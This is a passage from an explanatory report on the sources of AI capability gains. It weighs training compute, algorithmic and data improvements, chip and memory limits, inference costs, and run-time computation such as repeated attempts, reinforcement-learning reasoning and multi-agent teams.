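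The last two rows come from a check by Mertens and colleagues, who reran the analysis without Thompson's estimates. This made DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the top model of the last period, and compute still looked dominant. But their figure for the model's training compute, 10^25.8 operations, matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion of its parameters. The model uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, and if the calculation counts only those, compute explains about a quarter of the rise.

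The slope is uncertain too. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, and the gain from shared methods is 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Exaggerated compute figures for the largest models would flatten the slope in this way. The evidence still supports the claim that compute mattered a great deal at the frontier up to early 2025, but not that it explains 80 to 90 per cent.

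### Distillation, targeting and the missing reasoning models

Some other weaknesses make methods look better than they were. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and estimates usually leave out the larger model's compute. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold among major developers, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what remained to imitate the original. The original had taken more compute than Flan-UL2, so only someone who already has it gets the 50-fold saving. Microsoft, estimated to be 60 times as efficient as small developers, trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text, much of it written by larger models.

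Training aimed at exam questions has a similar effect. It raises scores without much compute, so the regression attributes the gain to better methods even if the model is no more useful for other tasks. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with hard mathematics problems, the gain from shared methods grew to 11-fold and the spread in efficiency between models grew to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics.

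The data end in March 2025, which has the opposite effect of making compute look more important. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for run-time compute. Including these models lowers the estimate of how much frontier progress depends on scale, though compute remains the largest factor. The shift away from scale became clearer soon after March 2025. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

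In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, which includes reasoning models and is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because compute and methods both improve over time, their effects are hard to tell apart, so they estimated the effect of compute from families of Meta's Llama models that differed only in scale. On average, a model's capability rose by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which compute increased.

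GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. With the hardware estimate, training compute would account for 0.30 to 0.55 of that 0.49-point gain, which is most or all of it. The reasoning model o3, released two months after GPT-4.5, scores 2.51. It used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, so training compute accounts for at most 0.18 of its 0.91-point gain over GPT-4, or about a fifth. The answer for early 2025 therefore depends on whether one takes GPT-4.5 or o3 as the frontier model. Part of o3's gain comes from the compute it uses to reason at run time.

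Across the whole trend, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 points a year and that better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3, slightly more than half. But the slopes for the three Llama families were quite different, and the plausible range for methods runs from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, or from a fifth to nine tenths of the progress.

### What the better methods were

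*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper also led by Anson Ho, covers a longer period. It analysed hundreds of published models and estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while raw compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude. By that estimate, methods account for a little under 40 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The estimate assumes that all laboratories are equally good at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls this assumption clearly false and cites an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that progress may have been as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

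Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by replacing the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones, one at a time. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gave a predicted 21.7-fold advantage over the older LSTM architecture, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain at this scale stayed below 100-fold.

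They could explain much more by extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, where they reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rebalancing, which trains smaller models on more text, accounts for another 3.7. Together they give a factor of about 1,300, or 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The transformer alone makes up 72 per cent. Mixture-of-experts designs add a factor of two, a figure taken from other research.

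By this account, architecture contributed a great deal, but almost all of that came from one step in 2017. The reconstruction is uncertain, though, because it extrapolates from tiny models across several orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two architectures' scaling exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two big changes would still make up most of that total.

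### Why the gains grow with scale

In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, transformers made better use of additional compute than LSTMs. The reducible part of the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the transformer, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore cuts it by 14 per cent for the LSTM and 19 per cent for the transformer. This may be because a transformer can look back at each earlier token, while an LSTM must store everything it has read in a memory of fixed size.

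Let f(C) be the transformer's compute-equivalent gain, so that it needs only C/f(C) to match an LSTM trained with C. At equal loss,

A₁ C^−0.067 = A₂ (C/f)^−0.093

where A₁ and A₂ are constants. Solving for f shows that it grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by about 48. With equal exponents, the advantage would be the same at every scale.

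The Chinchilla rebalancing also gains value with scale, but for a different reason, which is that models following the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues became increasingly short of data as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula in which correcting this shortage yields a gain of 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets and about 46-fold at 10²⁵ operations. The last figure is hypothetical, because developers had abandoned the old advice before budgets reached that size. The formula also uses the 2022 scaling constants, which a later replication corrected.

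A developer who adopted all the reconstructed improvements with a budget of 10¹⁶ operations would have gained about 20-fold, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets. The remaining factor of about 170 required both the new methods and the larger budgets. No measurement can determine whether to credit it to methods, which makes progress in algorithms look fast, or to compute, which makes it look slow.

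The measured rate of progress in methods depends on which baseline new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. The models' efficiency advantage grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two when measured against an ordinary transformer.

Recent improvements may also depend on scale, but this is less clear. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the effect of compute on scores grew stronger between 2022 and 2025. Their estimates suggest that it did, but are too imprecise to rule out no change. Nearly all the models in their data were already transformers, so the study could not have detected the effect of switching to transformers, the largest known improvement that depends on scale.

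### How much of it was data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text, chosen to suit the tasks they want a model to do well. Millidge thinks advances in the algorithms themselves have recently begun to matter more, especially in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gives no useful signal to a model that never succeeds, and Millidge notes that it works partly because base models have become good enough to succeed at some tasks from the start.

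In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of openly published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase.

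They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. Fully independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold (12 times 3.7), but the newest recipe and data together improved efficiency by only about 15-fold in total, or 1.57-fold a year, so the gains overlap here too. Small models also benefit more from careful filtering, because they have less capacity to spare for useless text, so the result may overstate the role of data at the frontier.

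Patel and Han think the main contribution of work on the models themselves was to make larger amounts of compute usable at all, and they warn against concluding that this work achieved little. Big training runs tend to become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and many of the best-known innovations removed one of these problems. Such an innovation might save no compute in a small experiment, yet the larger run would have failed without it. A regression would attribute the resulting progress to compute.

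### How fast methods are improving

Estimates of yearly progress in methods differ widely. The yearly figure for Mertens and colleagues comes from spreading their 7.5-fold gain over the 19 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods.

| Estimate | Period | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019 to 2025 | 1.6-fold, at 10¹⁹ operations |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold, at frontier budgets |
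| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022 to 2025 | about 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | early 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

The two lowest figures come from controlled experiments with small models, which leave out reinforcement learning and most distillation. The higher ones come from comparing finished models, so they include more of what developers do but also more of the errors described above. Ho's best guess is the only one meant to cover all of training, including the reasoning methods behind much of the progress since late 2024. At that rate, efficiency would have grown a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Ho doubts that the differences between their algorithms can explain that much. He suspects that most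 of the gain came from better data and the growing returns to a few older ideas.

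## What do chips and infrastructure contribute?

Hardware determines how much compute a developer can use for training and how large a model it can run afterwards. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Much of that capacity goes unused because the chips often wait for data from memory or other chips.

### How hardware limits a model

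Arithmetic speed sets the minimum time for a training run. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run cluster gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. At this rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 30,000 chips a little over three months.

Memory capacity limits the size of the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so a model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each needs at least two chips. The H100's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads this memory, is 3.35 terabytes a second. Bandwidth matters most when a trained model writes text, because the model produces one token at a time and the chips must reread the weights for each one.

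Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for a model on a single chip, leaving out the extra cost of long texts:

time per token = max(pN/W, 2Nb/C)

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, W the memory bandwidth, C the chip's operations per second and b the number of users it serves together. The first term is the time to read the weights and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip reads the weights once for all the users, so extra users don't slow it down until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, which happens when b exceeds pC/2W. For an H100 with two-byte weights, that threshold is about 295 users, whatever the size of the model.

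Spreading a model over more chips shortens both times, but the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer. In a simple version of Erdil's model, the resulting delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips. For Llama 2 70B on H100s, this version gives a top speed of about 236 tokens a second, reached with 26 chips. With 100 chips, the speed drops to 162 tokens a second.

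The speed of the links between chips also matters. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculate that DeepSeek-V3 can generate at most 67 tokens a second for each user over links that carry 50 GB a second. With the 900 GB-a-second links inside Nvidia's newer racks, the theoretical limit is about 1,200 tokens a second.

Large clusters also break down more often. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 2,000 chips would have a failure every 22 hours, and one of 100,000 chips every 26 minutes. A single failure can force a training run to restart from its last saved state. Zhao and colleagues also warn that some errors escape the hardware's own checks and can damage a model without anyone noticing.

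Because of these limits, arithmetic speed alone is a poor measure of hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### A worked example

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB at four bits (half a byte) each. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models Kimi's performance on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, and the table compares that rack with a server of eight older H100s. Besides the parameters, memory has to hold a cache of intermediate results for each user, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Kimi's cache takes about 0.28 GB for 8,000 tokens and 4.5 GB for 128,000.

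| | 8 H100 chips | 72 GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 13,400 GB |
| Memory left after the weights | 140 GB | 12,900 GB |
| Users with 8,000 tokens each | 500 | 46,000 |
| Users with 128,000 tokens each | 31 | 2,900 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 26.8 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Time to read all the weights | 18.7 ms | 0.87 ms |
| Readings per second | 54 | 1,150 |

A model with 1.6 trillion parameters would not fit on the older server. The last row shows roughly the maximum number of tokens per second for each user on a busy machine. Many companies raise this limit with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass.

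The price depends on how many users share each reading of the weights. Suppose the rack costs $300 an hour (an invented figure), and each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. By Epoch AI's formulas, the arithmetic for a round of answers takes 1.5 milliseconds per user. Reading the weights 1,000 times takes 868 milliseconds, and reading the caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic and the memory reads can overlap, so the slower of the two determines how long the round takes.

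| Users at once | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole rack | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 | 77 cents |
| 869 | 770 | 667,000 | 12.5 cents |
| 2,000 | 330 | 667,000 | 12.5 cents |

Up to 869 users, sharing makes the output much cheaper and only slightly slower. Beyond that, more users slow the output without lowering its cost. Real systems fall well short of these ideal figures. When Epoch AI compared its formulas with measured runs, the chips reached 65 per cent of their arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Moonshot's service generates about 35 tokens a second and charges $4 per million.

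Chips generate far fewer tokens per second when inputs are long. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi if each request had 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. That 40-fold drop overstates the slowdown for agents, which can reuse much of their cache from one step to the next. It still shows why developers of agents care so much about reducing the compute needed for attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones.

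### Designs that suit the hardware

Mixture-of-experts models reduce computation but not memory use. Kimi, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, but the chips must hold all the subnetworks, or experts, that a token might need. According to Zhao and colleagues, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

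Low-precision arithmetic stores numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the weights take up and the time it takes to read them. In DeepSeek's tests on two smaller models, training with 8-bit numbers reduced accuracy by less than 0.25 per cent.

DeepSeek also reduced the memory and computation that attention needs. V3 stores a compressed cache of 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. V4 also merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, and in some layers each new token attends to only some of the merged entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that with a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the cache that V3.2 needs, even though it uses more parameters for each token.

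### Making up for weaker chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. The links between chips in the same server carry 400 GB a second instead of the H100's 900, and those between servers are slower still. Each token goes to eight of the 256 experts in a layer, which could be on eight different servers. DeepSeek therefore put the experts in eight groups, one per server, and allowed each token to visit at most four servers. That at least halved the worst-case traffic between servers. The cluster reached 39 to 44 per cent of its peak arithmetic speed, depending on how one counts attention. *DeepSeek-V4* drops the four-server limit, so that part of V3's design existed only because of the hardware.

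DeepSeek published no figure for the same cluster without these measures, but Huawei published a before-and-after comparison for its own Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Huawei's engineers reorganized the traffic between chips, ran it during the calculations and moved some data temporarily to other memory. Utilization rose from 18.9 to 30.0 per cent of peak speed, so each chip did about 1.6 times as much useful work in the same time.

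They also adapted the model's shape to the chip. After simulating about 10,000 designs, they chose one with 61 layers, which trained nearly 15 per cent faster than the same design with 66. Choosing a shape for speed makes sense if shape has little effect on loss, as Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020.

A 1.6-fold gain is large for engineering work but has a small effect on capability. The slope estimated by Mertens and colleagues implies that 1.6 times the compute would raise a test score from 50 per cent to about 54. A gain of that size also can't make up for a large shortage of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

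### The hardware lottery

Adapting models to existing chips may also narrow the range of ideas researchers pursue. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to the matrix multiplications neural networks rely on. Progress came when researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

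Specialized chips make unusual ideas more expensive to try. Capsule networks, a new design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. According to Hooker's essay, developing a new chip for such an idea would have taken two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, which refines a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it token by token. Researchers may neglect this method because chip makers optimize for transformers.

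The argument complicates Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", since some methods that won by exploiting computation may have won because they suited the kind of computation that was cheap. But Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The transformer is also a partial counterexample to the argument. It suits graphics chips because it can process all the tokens of a training text at once, while the older LSTM has to process them in order. Yet the transformer also won in the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, which counted only operations and so ignored this advantage.

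### How the test machine changes the score

In a coding test, an agent installs software and runs programs on a virtual machine, so the machine's limits can affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares one Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, using the same harness throughout. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, which shut down a task's machine as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory.

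Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Tripling the resources from the strictest setting cut infrastructure errors from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent but barely changed the score, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data science packages, which uses up a small machine's memory before they have written any code. Others program the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Changing the machine can therefore help one model more than another.

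The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic found the same pattern in several of its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers document and match their settings.

When a test has a time limit, faster chips let a model write more tokens before time runs out. Anthropic notes that time limits sometimes matter but gives no figure for their effect. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0, which allows eight hours for every task. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole test, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

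Faulty tasks can change scores even more. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking.

### What the money buys

By June 2026, the largest cloud companies were spending four times as much on capital projects as when GPT-4 came out, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

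Only a small part of the compute budget goes to the training runs that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this share for three companies, using stock-market filings for the two Chinese ones.

| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
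| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI, citing press accounts, reports that OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on serving users in 2024. Together, these figures imply that about 7 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending went to final training runs, 66 per cent to other research and development, and 26 per cent to serving. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably accounted for a larger share of the computation actually performed. Serving's share of spending may have grown since, because demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year.

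### Evidence for scale or for the system?

Chips support both model scale and the surrounding system, so large spending on them does not by itself show that larger models are responsible for progress. Final training runs add to scale, and serving users adds run-time compute. The largest known share of the spending goes to research, which fits neither category well because experiments help developers find better methods and data that get more capability from each unit of training compute.

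A hardware improvement can also help both the model and the system around it. In reinforcement learning, a model has to write huge numbers of practice answers, and Zhao and colleagues describe the speed of writing them as a critical bottleneck. Faster memory and links therefore reduce the time it takes to train a model and to let it reason for longer afterwards.

One way to decide whether a result counts towards scale or the surrounding system is to check whether the hardware changed the model's weights. The 6 points on Terminal-Bench came from the system, because the model stayed the same. Huawei's 1.6-fold gain counts towards scale, because it let the company do more training with the same chips.

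## What does more computation at run time add?

Developers and users can use extra run-time compute in several ways. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt the task many times. A search program can build an answer step by step and use a checker to discard bad steps. Several agents can also divide the work. The benefit depends heavily on the task, especially on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

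### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem one time in 20 has a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in 100. But someone still has to find the right answer among the 100. A random pick would be right 5 per cent of the time, the same as a single attempt.

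An unreliable checker solves only part of this problem. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer it accepts. That answer is right with probability p / (p + (1 − p)f). The last column of the table uses f = 5 per cent.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 | Accepted answer is right |
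|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% | 83% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 17% |

More attempts don't improve the last column, so on hard problems a better checker can help more than extra computation. Without a checker, a system can return the most common answer among its attempts, but this works only when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong answer.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. An open-weight model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 per cent. The open-weight model fixed some bugs easily and others almost never. If it had had the same 15.9 per cent chance on every bug, it would have fixed 82 per cent with ten attempts and practically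 all of them with 250.

Today's best models show the same pattern on much easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 per cent correctly with one attempt and 97.9 per cent with four. If its errors were independent between attempts, four attempts would have removed almost all of them, so it must repeat nearly all of its remaining errors every time.

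Search can take much less computation than repeated attempts if a checker can judge each step. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 194 attempts, or about 9,700 steps. If a checker rejects each bad step immediately, the model needs only about 56 steps. Real proofs fall somewhere in between, because a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof.

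### How long reasoning became part of the model

In 2023, people who wanted a model to reason step by step usually asked for it in the prompt, or used a harness that made the model draft, criticize and revise. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to do this without being asked.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical training procedure. The model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, each with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning followed by a solution. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt gets 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the model's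 weights to make the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely.

If checking a calculation or trying a second approach leads to more right answers, training makes those habits more common, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. Reasoning can become so long that it destabilizes training, so Khatri and colleagues cut it off by inserting a sentence to tell the model that time is up. The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or always fails, because every attempt's score then equals the average.

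The learned habits are part of the model, but using them takes run-time compute. On Kelly and colleagues' main measure, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0 per cent with reasoning switched off and 44.7 per cent with high reasoning effort.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solves as reinforcement learning continues:

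R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the model reaches half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a run reaches 20 per cent of the possible gain at half of M, 50 per cent at M, 80 per cent at twice M and 94 per cent at four times M. Doubling compute therefore adds much less once a run is well past M.

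In a test on a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The ceiling for this recipe was about 61 per cent, but ceilings varied with the method. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Allowing outputs of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling.

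Model size mattered too. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, overtook the small model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. At least in this experiment, more reinforcement learning on a small model was a poor substitute for using a larger one.

It isn't clear that frontier developers are near such a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so a good fit there can't distinguish a method that will soon level off from one that won't.

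Developers also started with little reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI's compute for this stage grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3. At R1-Zero's share, a developer could increase reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it used as much compute as pretraining. Beyond that point, a tenfold increase would take as much compute as a tenfold increase in pretraining.

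### Where longer reasoning helps

Kelly and colleagues also varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four similar ones. On their main measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each.

Going from low to high effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 35.3 to 67.6 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon from 63.1 to 80.5 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra lost at least 18 points at low effort. The first bit of reasoning often helps most. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 78 per cent of its high-effort improvement at low effort. Some models gained almost nothing from more effort, such as Gemini 4 Neon, which scored about the same at its lowest and highest settings.

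The type of question made an even bigger difference. On mathematical and algorithmic questions, high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent. On questions about images, such as counting mugs or naming the colours of letters, it raised the score only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent. Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, most often about position, direction or number.

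A likely explanation is that a chain of reasoning can catch an arithmetic mistake but can't recover a detail the model missed in the image. The models in this test had no tools, so they couldn't enlarge part of a picture and look again. Tools may reduce some perception errors but not others. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test of visual reasoning, running models in an agent loop cut three common kinds of perception error by about a fifth each. A fourth kind, mistaking objects that overlap in a picture for objects lined up in space, fell only from 102 cases to 101.

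### Teams of agents

Many products now split a job among several agents, each running its own copy of a model. Such teams are hard to evaluate because they usually use more computation than a single agent, and may have different prompts and tools. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, kept the prompts, the tools and the maximum total number of steps the same. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in four kinds of team:

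- independent agents, whose results the system merges without comparing them
- a centralized team, in which one agent assigns the work and checks it
- a decentralized team, in which the agents debate with each other
- a hybrid of the centralized and decentralized designs

The table gives the average score of a single agent and the relative change for the best and worst kind of team.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
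|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralized) |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in a Minecraft game | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

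On average, teams scored 0.3 per cent lower than single agents. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations. In the Minecraft game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move the materials and craft it. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and the team used up its budget on messages.

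Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Six benchmarks are weak evidence for a general threshold, and office tasks are an exception, since they had the highest single-agent score in the table and decentralized teams still improved on it. Command-line tasks and financial analysis had almost the same single-agent score, but only financial analysis gained much from teams. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to matter more than the single-agent score. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration.

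Working in teams can also change how models compare. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models led Google's by 18.5 points when working alone, but by only 5 points in centralized teams. More capable models still did better on average in every kind of team, so the choice of model still mattered.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. The study also tests whether a team makes better use of a fixed budget, which matters less to someone with a larger one. By its estimate, teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. Using that many more tokens may be worthwhile if it solves a problem that has been open for years.

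### Two mathematical results from autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, AI systems solved two well-known problems in theoretical computer science. Lean has checked both proofs, so the answers are not in doubt. It is much less clear how much the surrounding system contributed.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how often a computer must read its input. The theorem implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. PSI then gave the system related problems, and it improved the result twice while working on them. 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查*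 (2026) adds that AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof, while PSI's David Turturean reviewed the paper.

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still need to check that the statement means what they think it does. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that the formalization covers the original conjecture as well as PSI's main theorem. Human experts have also worked through the proof.

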